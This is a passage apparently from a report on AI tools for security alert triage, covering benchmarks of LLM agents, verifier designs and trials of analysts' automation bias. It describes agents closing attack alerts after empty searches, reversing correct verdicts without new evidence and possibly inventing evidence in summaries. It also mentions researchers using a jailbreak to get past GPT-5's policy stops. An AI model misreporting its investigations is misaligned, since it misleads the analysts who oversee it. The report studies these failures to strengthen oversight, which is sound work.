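| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% → 100% | 78% → 63% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 100% → 80.7% | 76% → 78% |
| Access to stored credentials | 19 | 100% → 100% | 91% → 54% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% |

For suspicious programs, REFINE missed about 12 of the 60 later threats, even though it had caught every earlier one and its accuracy had risen slightly. ACE, a rival method that accumulates rules as it learns, caught 99.2% of the earlier threats but only 58% of the later ones. The same LLM without any learned rules caught 77.3% of the later threats. On these alerts, learning from past decisions made ACE perform much worse than the LLM alone, while REFINE caught about two more of the 60 threats than the LLM alone.

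REFINE's errors on the credential alerts were safer. It still caught all 19 threats but sent many more harmless alerts to analysts. Chen and colleagues traced the increase to new software, since 88% of the harmless alerts in the later set came from programs that were not in the earlier set. The analysts' standards may therefore not have changed.

The proposed remedy is to discard old decisions and relearn the rules from recent ones whenever accuracy drops or a missed threat turns up in a sample of closed alerts. It can take a very long time for a missed threat to turn up in the sample.

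### How many closed alerts a firm would have to re-check

Suppose a firm re-checks *n* randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no attack. If the true miss rate among closed alerts is *q*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small. The table applies this to the illustrative SOC used earlier, where each day 10 real attacks arrive and the tool closes 9,790 alerts. Each re-check takes 15 minutes.

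| Clean re-checks | Upper bound on miss rate | Missed attacks a day still possible | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 98 | 75 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.8 | 750 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 7,500 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 15,000 |

The bound in the first row is useless because it is higher than the total number of attacks. Even 3,000 clean re-checks, which would look thorough in an audit report, barely rule out a tool that closes every attack it receives. To show that no more than one in 20,000 closed alerts is a missed attack, which is about the tool's true rate in the example, the firm needs 60,000 clean re-checks. That is more than a year's work for eight analysts. At 100 re-checks a day it would take 600 days, and by then the firm would probably have retrained the model and changed some of its detection rules.

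Some SOCs would need to re-check even more closed alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that SOC, re-checking 30,000 closed alerts and finding no attacks would barely rule out the possibility that the tool had closed every attack.

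The firm would also need the sample to contain no misses. A tool with a true miss rate of one in 20,000 would produce three misses, on average, in a sample of 60,000, and would produce none only 5% of the time. With three misses, the upper bound rises to about one in 7,700. A sample with no misses is likely only if the tool's true miss rate is much lower than the bound. At one miss in 200,000, the chance is 74%.

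This assumes that reviewers recognise every missed attack. If they recognise only 80%, the firm needs 75,000 re-checks. Faster reviews would save money, but reviewers would probably recognise fewer of the missed attacks. Most triage decisions at Sophos took between 1 and 16 minutes, and a reviewer who spent one minute on the Singapore login would probably not find out about the new phone.

Sophos could estimate AACT's miss rate much more easily because its misses were more common. If 1.36% of closed alerts were misses, a random sample of 3,000 closed alerts would contain about 41. The misses were more common partly because Sophos counted every closed alert that deserved an investigation as a miss, and many of those would turn out not to be attacks.

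### Finding misses with fewer checks

A firm can re-check the riskiest closures more often. Suppose a tenth of the closed alerts contain 80% of the missed attacks. If reviewers took their 100 daily re-checks from that tenth, they would find a miss about every 25 days, compared with every 196 days for a random sample. The right tenth is hard to identify. It would be safer to choose alerts by what the attacker could reach, such as accounts that can release payments, than by how close they scored to the closing threshold, because AACT may score an attack far below the threshold if analysts mislabelled similar alerts. It would also be safer to keep re-checking a smaller random sample of the other closed alerts.

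Planting attacks is much more efficient than re-checking closed alerts. A firm's own testers can imitate a stolen password or an intruder on a laptop and see whether the tool closes the resulting alerts. The formula is the same, but *n* now counts planted attacks. If the tool escalates all 60 planted attacks, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of attacks of that kind. In the illustrative SOC, missing 5% of attacks would mean missing half an attack a day, or one in every 20,000 closed alerts. Sixty tests therefore give the same bound as 60,000 re-checks, because every test contains an attack, which is very rare among closed alerts.

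The bound applies only to attacks like the planted ones, and 60 variations on one stolen password are closer to one test than to 60. REFINE's results also rest on small samples. Catching five out of five threats is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%, and catching 19 out of 19 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 15%.

Planted attacks could also corrupt a tool that learns from analysts. If an analyst investigates a planted login, discovers it was a test and labels it benign, AACT would count that label when it scored the next real one. Turcotte and colleagues removed alerts from test and demonstration customers before training. A bank that runs tests on its live systems would also need to keep the resulting alerts out of the running counts.

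Incident reviews are slower but use real attacks. When a firm discovers an attack some other way, such as through a customer's complaint about a missing payment, it can search the closed alerts for earlier signs of the same intruder. Sophos learned of its two missed incidents this way. A review can show which rule or label caused the miss, and therefore which other closures to reopen. It cannot give a miss rate, because it leaves out every attack that nobody has discovered.

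## How language-model agents fail at alert triage

Unlike AACT, an LLM agent can check other activity on an account before it decides. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues tested whether agents do this well enough to close alerts by giving five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts. The best design closed 40.4% of the attack alerts as harmless, and the worst closed 70.2%.

### The ALERT-BENCH test

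The ALERT-BENCH test uses public logs from a company network, labelled to show which events belong to an attack. The researchers replayed four days of logs into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and its detection rules raised alerts. During those four days, an attacker scanned the company's web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, the software behind its website. The attacker also scanned for other services and gained extra privileges on a machine.

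Each agent starts with only one alert. It can look up related alerts, search the security records for a name or address, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and check which machine an identifier refers to. It must decide what to search for and when to stop, then escalate or dismiss the alert and justify the decision. This is closer to an analyst's job than earlier tests were. For example, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) supplied each alert with the network recording needed to judge it.

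ALERT-BENCH scores the verdict against a hidden label and does not score the justification. The main measure is F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of attack alerts that the agent escalates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system needs high precision and high recall to get a high F1. All five designs ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table's counts for ReAct and Self-Refine were calculated from other figures in the paper.

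| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 3 | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 (54%) |
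| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check itself | 10 | 158 (70%) |

Direct-Prompt performed best and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). It reached an F1 of 0.744 with about 5,000 tokens per alert, while CoVe reached 0.371 with about 33,000. Direct-Prompt raised almost no false alarms, so nearly all of its errors were missed attacks. Self-Consistency sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, the lowest share of the five designs. A manager who tracked only workload would have picked it, although it missed more than half of the attack alerts.

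### What went wrong in the investigations

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An agent investigating the Singapore login might search for failed logins and find none, because the attacker had the right password. It might then search for earlier alerts about the Singapore address and find none, because the attacker had never used it before. These results are correct, but a login with a stolen password would produce them.

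Across the five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and 211 of those (18.4%) were attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so the agents would have done about as well by dismissing alerts at random. In the illustrative SOC, where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, dismissing alerts without checking records would be right about 99.9% of the time and would be easy to mistake for good judgement.

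This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise. However, Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed similarly on the 120 attack alerts where both retrieved records, escalating 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often retrieved no records.

When agents reconsidered a verdict and reversed it, they usually introduced an error. Self-Refine reversed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. CoVe's reversals corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had not retrieved any new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it already had. For example, an agent might find an employee's new phone and propose escalation, then suggest a business trip as an innocent explanation and close the alert without checking whether the employee was travelling. Self-Refine more often made the opposite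 error of escalating harmless alerts, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. The number of attack alerts CoVe caught fell from 121 to 67.

The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though analysts may never look at a dismissed alert again. All five designs made roughly as many tool calls before dismissing as before escalating, and four of them retrieved fewer records before dismissing. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that found anything before dismissing an alert, compared with 1.24 before escalating one. On the Singapore login, that could mean dismissing the alert after reading only the employee's earlier logins.

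### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to prevent these failures. It splits the work among three LLM roles and one piece of ordinary software.

1. The Strategist, an LLM, decides what to search for. The Executor, which contains no LLM, runs the searches and writes the results to a ledger that the agents can add to but not overwrite. It records a search that found nothing differently from one that failed to run.
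2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.
3. The Adversary sees the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for unsupported claims, contradictory evidence and gaps.
4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the challenge. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate. To dismiss, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete investigation. It can also order another round of searches, up to a total of three rounds.

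In one case, a user logged in to a mail account seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack, because the logins seemed too close together for a person. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

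On the same alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven attack alerts, compared with Direct-Prompt's 91, and raised 12 false alarms. Its F1 was 0.958, and each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. If those error rates held in the illustrative SOC, AIDA would escalate about 127 alerts a day, of which 9.7 would be real attacks, a precision of 7.6%. It would also wrongly close a real attack about every three days.

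### Where the improvement came from

ALERT-BENCH is a weaker test of investigation than it seems, because a system could score well mainly by recognising web scanning. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have had an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's. Nobody could have known in advance that these rules would separate the alerts so well, and on many websites the same errors have harmless causes.

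AIDA's instructions help with this by telling the Strategist that a scanning alert may be the only sign of the attack, and that finding no related events does not make it harmless. This advice is sound, and the researchers calibrated the instructions on 170 separate alerts, but those alerts came from the same four days.

Without the Adversary and Judge, the Strategist reached an F1 of 0.917 on a subset of 300 alerts, compared with 0.952 for the full system. Both caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts. The full system raised one false alarm instead of five, but used more than five times as many tokens. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist in the full test, it correctly dismissed a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had marked for dismissal, and it never ordered a second round of searches.

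The choice of attacks is a bigger problem for a bank. All 433 alerts about successful mail logins in the sample were harmless, so an agent could have dismissed every one without making a mistake. The test therefore shows little about how AIDA would handle a stolen password.

AIDA also did well on a second recording with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the attack alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had tried only once during a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three LLM roles dismissed it.

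### What a reader of the summary could notice

An analyst who reviews an agent's work may see only its final summary, and would notice some of the following errors more easily than others. ALERT-BENCH does not count these errors separately.

| Error | Example from the Singapore login | Could a reader of the summary notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | The agent reports a VPN session that the SIEM does not contain | No, unless the reader looks up the session |
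| Real evidence wrongly read | The agent finds the phone registered at 09:11 and calls it a routine upgrade | Yes, if the summary gives the time and the Singapore address |
| Search stopped too early | The agent finds no failed logins and closes the alert | Only if the summary lists the searches and the reader knows what else to check |
| Right verdict, wrong reason | On another day the employee really is using the VPN, but the agent closes the alert because the address has no earlier alerts | Possibly, but a reader who agrees with the verdict has little reason to examine it |

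Evidence grounding, which ties each claim to a record the system retrieved, works best against invented evidence. In AIDA, only the Executor can write search results to the ledger, so an invented VPN session would have no entry there. The Adversary checks for missing entries before an analyst sees the case, whereas Gupta and Mittal's citation rule relied on the analyst to follow the link.

Neither the citation rule nor grounding stops an agent from ending its search too early. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* addresses this with a workflow that first runs a fixed set of queries to show the LLM what data is available. The LLM then chooses what to search for, extracts the raw evidence and gives a verdict. The same LLM was significantly less accurate without the workflow. *I2C-GRPO* (2026), which covers alerts about attempts to flood a service with traffic, instead trains the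 model by rewarding questions that uncover facts a panel has ranked as important.

A correct verdict reached for the wrong reason is the hardest of these errors to count, because a test that scores only verdicts counts it as a success. In 937 of the 5,110 investigations of harmless alerts, the agent correctly dismissed the alert without retrieving any records. Some of those alerts may have contained enough information to justify dismissal. In the other cases the agent was right by luck, and the same reasoning would also have led it to dismiss an alert about a real attack.

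Shorter summaries can make all of this harder to see. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models to explain each verdict in three to five bullet points. For each training example, an LLM wrote a 10-to-15-step explanation for an alert whose correct label was known, and an algorithm kept the steps that most affected the predicted probability of that label, relative to their length. The trained models graded risk correctly 94.2% of the time. But that figure does not measure whether an analyst could spot a wrong verdict from the bullets, and a summary that short has little room to list the searches that found nothing.

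### Dividing the work by type of alert

In CORTEX, the first agent chooses among seven workflows, such as impossible travel, changed credentials or unusual file access, and can send an alert to more than one. Each workflow has its own agent, which follows a set procedure. Wei and colleagues require the final report to be based on the results of these agents' lookups.

For the Singapore login, the travel workflow would compare the distance with the time between logins, and the credentials workflow would check for account changes and find the new phone. The agents would not have to come up with these checks themselves, so they would be less likely to stop too early. But if the first agent did not send the alert to the credentials workflow, nobody would look for the phone. Fixed thresholds could also let a suspicious login through. The workflow for logins to online software escalates only if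 there are at least three abnormal signs, so a login with two would be missed unless another workflow caught it.

Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single LLM, with and without tools, on investigations from companies' real SOCs.

| System | F1 on alerts that needed action | Reported false-positive rate | Tokens per alert | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single LLM, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 seconds |
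| Single LLM with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 seconds |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 seconds |

One strength of the data is that it comes from real investigations. It also covers logins and account changes, which few of the attacks in ALERT-BENCH involve. But the analysts' final decisions serve as the correct answers, so an attack they missed would presumably count as harmless.

The reported false-positive rate is also hard to interpret. The paper defines it as covering "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth". Read literally, this describes alerts that the system closed but should have escalated, which are false negatives. The researchers probably meant the usual rate of harmless alerts wrongly escalated. If they meant the literal definition, 14.2% of the alerts CORTEX closed needed action. Recall would help settle this, but the paper lists it as a measure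 without reporting it in the results.

Wei and colleagues also do not name the underlying model when they describe their experiments, so another team could not easily repeat them. They acknowledge that CORTEX may be sensitive to changes in the data, malicious instructions hidden in its input and lookups that return incomplete information.

### Can one model check another?

AIDA's Adversary and Judge are LLMs that check another LLM's work. Okada, Oba and Yanai (*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, 2026) studied whether an LLM can judge SOCs' written reports on alerts. They drew up a checklist from 13 published guides and interviews with 15 practitioners. Their system, MESSALA, first has an LLM rate the report against the checklist in general terms. It then breaks each item into specific points to look for in that report, and combines the two assessments into a score from 1 to 5 with written feedback.

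Across 50 reports, MESSALA's scores correlated at 0.64 with human ratings when it ran on GPT-4.1, and at 0.66 on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. A simple prompt with the same checklist did almost as well, at 0.63 and 0.65, but tended to score reports too generously. The correlation depended heavily on the model, falling to 0.38 with Google's Gemma 3.

The researchers then planted defects in 44 good reports, for example by deleting the reasons for a conclusion. They report that MESSALA found 86.4% of the defects (38 of 44), but that includes nine it identified only partly. It clearly identified 29 (66%), compared with 16 for the simple prompt.

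These results do not show that an LLM judge can catch a wrong verdict. The judge reads the report but not the logs, so it could not tell that a VPN session was invented. It might even give that report a higher score, because an invented session makes a report look better supported, whereas deleting an explanation makes it look thin. All 40 real reports in the study concluded that the alert was harmless, and the researchers did not test whether the judge could recognise an attack wrongly described as harmless.

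LLM judges may also overrate the output of other LLMs. Three practitioners rated the accuracy of MESSALA's feedback 3.67 out of 5 and that of the simple prompt's feedback 4.00. An LLM that answered the same questions rated both higher and reversed their order, giving MESSALA 4.41 and the simple prompt 4.15. With only three people rating 18 reports, the reversal could be due to chance.

The ALERT-BENCH results give a better idea of how often models share errors. All five designs missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, when about nine would be expected if they had missed attacks independently. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have caught the other 199 (88%), far more than any design caught alone, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms and had to pay to run all five. Self-Consistency also ran several investigations, but it took a majority vote, so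 two investigations that found nothing could outvote one that found the attack.

Using a model from another developer may not help much either. On the subset of 300 alerts, AIDA made five errors with GPT-4.1 and five with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from Alibaba. The two versions disagreed on only two alerts, so four of the five errors were the same. A bank that used one version to check the other would have exposed only one of the other's five errors. The numbers are small, and some attack alerts in the test are identical to harmless log entries apart from the time and process number, so any model could get them wrong.

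Sharing the first agent's evidence may matter as much for a checker as sharing its model. AIDA's Adversary cannot run searches, so when the Strategist retrieved only one record about the web address, the Adversary had no other record to compare it with. A checker would be more likely to find a missed attack if it started from the original alert and ran its own searches without seeing the first agent's work.

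### Newer models

The five designs ran only on GPT-4.1, so their failure rates may not apply to a tool that a bank buys now. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five models that anyone can download, and its F1 ranged from 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B. The far larger GPT-OSS 120B reached only 0.717, so size was a poor guide to performance. A firm that changes the model inside a triage tool would therefore need to retest the tool.

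Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both newer than GPT-4.1. Besides the alerts, they used 25 simulated incidents with 229 questions, such as which address an attacker had scanned from. The newer models did much better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but no model answered every question correctly in more than 8 of the 25 incidents. On questions about the contents of a computer's memory, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 87% correctly in easy incidents and 33% in hard ones. These tasks require deeper investigation than triage, so the scores can't be converted into a rate of missed alerts.

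None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of 2026, which would probably miss fewer attacks. It is unclear whether they would still close an alert because a search found nothing. Newer models may also bring problems that older ones did not have. GPT-5 stopped on some of the incidents with policy-violation errors, and Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules) to make it finish, which a bank could hardly do in its SOC.

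## Do analysts check what the AI tells them?

There is much less research on whether analysts notice an AI tool's mistakes than on the tools themselves. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product. When the product wrongly labelled a phishing email as harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the label missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who worked without the product.

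### What analysts ask an LLM

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations for attacks. About 31% of the questions were about commands, usually what a line of code in a log would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about scripts and other code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the questions.

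Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts make the decisions themselves, but the logs are weaker evidence for this than they seem. GPT-4 often could not have judged an alert, because it had no access to eSentire's systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Its answers about commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who asked only what a command did might still get an opinion on whether it was dangerous. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether analysts checked them.

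Some analysts noticed errors. Thirteen stopped using GPT-4 within two months, one of them after two wrong answers in a row. Two others kept using it for months after apparent errors. It is impossible to tell from the logs how many errors went unnoticed. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, says in its statement *AI cybersecurity study* that a follow-up will combine two years of data with analysts' own accounts.

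SOC staff themselves worry about overreliance on AI. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued LLMs for repetitive work such as reports but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they delegated more to LLMs, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks missed through overreliance. The interviewers partly prompted this concern, because overreliance was on their list of five risks to discuss.

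Delegating reports to AI also carries risks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with an LLM could save effort and were easier to read.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which had an interest in a good result. Still, the trial's design is much stronger than that of the pilots at banks and lenders, because Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to groups and planted wrong verdicts.

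Each analyst judged 25 emails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked through them in random order without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 had the same queue order but did not know an agent was involved. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and catching a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

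The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue had five malicious and 20 harmless emails, and the verdict was wrong for one of each. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts how accurate they were in their queue: about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

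In the headline results, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and had a 77% higher F1. Both figures depend on the assumptions that the agent makes no mistakes and that, like the product, it closes every email it considers harmless, so analysts spend no time on those emails. This automatic closing accounts for 83% of the gain in speed. With the planted error rates and a queue that is 20% malicious emails, the gain in speed falls from 6.5 times to 3.1 times.

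### When the agent was wrong

The next table covers all 25 emails, including those the product would normally close.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analyst also right | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Analyst also right | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analyst also wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Analyst also wrong | 46% | 17% |

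Bono reports in the abstract that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. This fairly describes the third row, although each analyst saw only one such error and the data are compatible with an increase of 20 points. The abstract omits the last row, where the difference is 29 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. That row also covers the more dangerous error, because the attack gets through.

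The order of the queue may explain part of the difference. Analysts with the agent reached the mislabelled attack after all the flagged emails, among emails that were nearly all harmless, while the control group could see it at any point in the queue. Results from the 59 analysts who had the same order without the verdicts could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report how they did on the mislabelled emails.

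The analysts who deferred to the agent may have been acting reasonably. They knew that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, and following those verdicts made them more accurate overall. Per queue, they correctly cleared about four more of the harmless emails that the agent had also cleared, and missed about 0.3 more attacks. They avoided roughly 14 false alarms for every extra attack they missed, which a bank might or might not find acceptable.

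### What the review added

The figures below, calculated from Bono's percentages, compare different ways to divide the work. They are averages per queue. The first row reflects only the errors that Bono planted.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 5 | Harmless emails cleared, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| Analysts alone | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Analysts review every verdict | 4.1 | 16.8 |
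| Agent closes "not malicious", analysts review the rest | 3.5 | 19.5 |

Analysts who reviewed every verdict caught almost exactly as many attacks as the agent would have caught alone. They caught about half of the attacks it had missed, but dismissed about one in eight of those it had found. They also did worse than the agent on harmless emails. A bank that measured only how often analysts corrected the agent would have overestimated the benefit of human review.

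Bono recommends the arrangement in the last row, arguing that analysts add little by reading emails the agent has cleared because they tend to agree with it. On these figures, that arrangement catches the fewest attacks, with recall of 70% against 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono finds a gap of four points, which is not statistically significant. But analysts overturned 54% of the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts, and having them read the cleared emails as well would raise recall from 70% to 81%. If 11.8% of reported emails were malicious, as in the original pool, analysts would read about 70 cleared emails for each extra attack caught, which many banks would probably accept.

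### Novices, experts and effort

Few experiments have deliberately given security analysts wrong advice. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead studied how 58 non-experts responded to whatever an LLM told them. With the LLM's help, the 34 people who judged phishing emails raised fewer false alarms, and the 24 who judged network traffic missed fewer intrusions. Participants accepted the LLM's suggestions more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. Each person judged only three emails or two samples of traffic with its help.

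The evidence is unclear on whether experts are harder to mislead. Bono recorded each analyst's experience but did not break down the results on wrong verdicts by experience. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8–9 points higher, which Bono attributes to junior staff handling more reported phishing day to day. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes earlier research as inconclusive on whether inexperience or time pressure makes the bias worse.

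The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger randomised experiment, outside security, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Triage may well create the same problem, because an analyst needs only one click to accept a recommendation to close an alert but has to start an investigation to reject it.

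Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the bias and four did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own jobs. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the answer. In Bono's trial, however, professionals did a realistic task for performance-based pay, and the wrong label still nearly tripled the rate of missed attacks.

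### Explanations and confidence scores

One possible remedy is to show analysts the reasons for the AI's verdict. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged four alerts with each display.

| Display | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
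| Explanation in two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual, stating what would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar that opens into an explanation | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The difference between the last two displays was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals also took the most mental effort. For the Singapore login, a counterfactual might be that the assistant would have recommended escalation if it had found no VPN session. The analyst would then know to check the VPN record.

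The study does not show whether any of the displays helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Rajhans does not report how often the recommendations were wrong, so participants may have scored higher by accepting more of the correct ones. The study also had no group working without AI. Decisions took about 20 seconds, while most triage decisions at Sophos took at least a minute. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

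Novices tended to accept the written explanations uncritically. Rajhans nevertheless recommends them as the default for junior analysts, with the counterfactual as a second step. That order seems backwards for a SOC, where junior analysts do most of the triage.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task. An explanation such as "The employee was on the VPN at 09:03", with a link to the session, meets that condition, but "This is consistent with the employee's usual behaviour" does not, because an analyst would have to go through weeks of logins to check it.

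### A simulation without analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that a confidence score is useful only if the analyst knows what score justifies escalation. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being an attack. Closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack, *M*. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, *F*. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice when

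*p* ≥ *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. Chowdhury and Tanvir used two standard classifiers to compare this threshold with two higher ones on a public dataset of network traffic. For the 9.1% threshold, they first calibrated the scores so that, for example, about 30% of alerts scored at 30% would be attacks.

| Escalate at | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
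|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The paper calls these three rows interfaces, but they come from a simulation with no human participants. The 70% row represents analysts who see an uncalibrated score and trust it too much. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that such analysts would escalate only alerts scoring above 70%, so the simulation cannot show that real analysts would. It does show that lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks and increases false alarms, as it would with any classifier.

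Some of the paper's detailed results are also weaker than its conclusions suggest. With the random forest, the 70% rule scored slightly better than the 50% rule on the paper's cost measure, because it avoided more than 4,000 false alarms and missed only 109 more attacks. A safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts had no effect, because it applied to scores between 45% and 55%, which the 9.1% threshold already escalated.

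The threshold formula is still useful for deciding which alerts to investigate. In the illustrative SOC, an average flagged alert has a 4.5% chance of being an attack, so investigating it is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs at least 21 times as much as a false alarm. If the ratio is ten to one, the bank should close the alert. An analyst who correctly reads a score as 4.5% still cannot decide whether to investigate without knowing roughly what ratio the bank has in mind.

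Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study to test the displays on 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but they left it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. Some passages of their paper read as if recruitment had already happened.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI tool misses 5% of attacks, and reviewers read every alert it closes and catch a share *r* of the attacks it missed. Then 5% × (1 − *r*) of attacks still get through. The table applies this formula to the illustrative SOC, assuming ten attacks a day and two minutes of review for each of the 9,791 closed alerts.

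| Misses overturned | Attacks still missed | Attacks rescued per day | Reading time per attack rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 0.10 | 3,260 hours |
| 54%, as in Bono's trial | 2.3% | 0.27 | 1,210 hours |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.40 | 820 hours |

The reading takes 326 hours a day, or the full shifts of 41 analysts. At 15 minutes per alert, the tool would have saved almost no work. The sampled checks that Chen and colleagues rely on are feasible, but they catch only the missed attacks that fall in the sample.

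The 54% is probably too optimistic for this queue, because wrong verdicts are much rarer here than in Bono's trial. One in 20 "not malicious" verdicts in the trial was wrong, while a reviewer in the illustrative SOC who read 240 closed alerts per shift would come across a missed attack only about once every 82 shifts. A reviewer who sees errors that rarely would find it hard to keep reading carefully.

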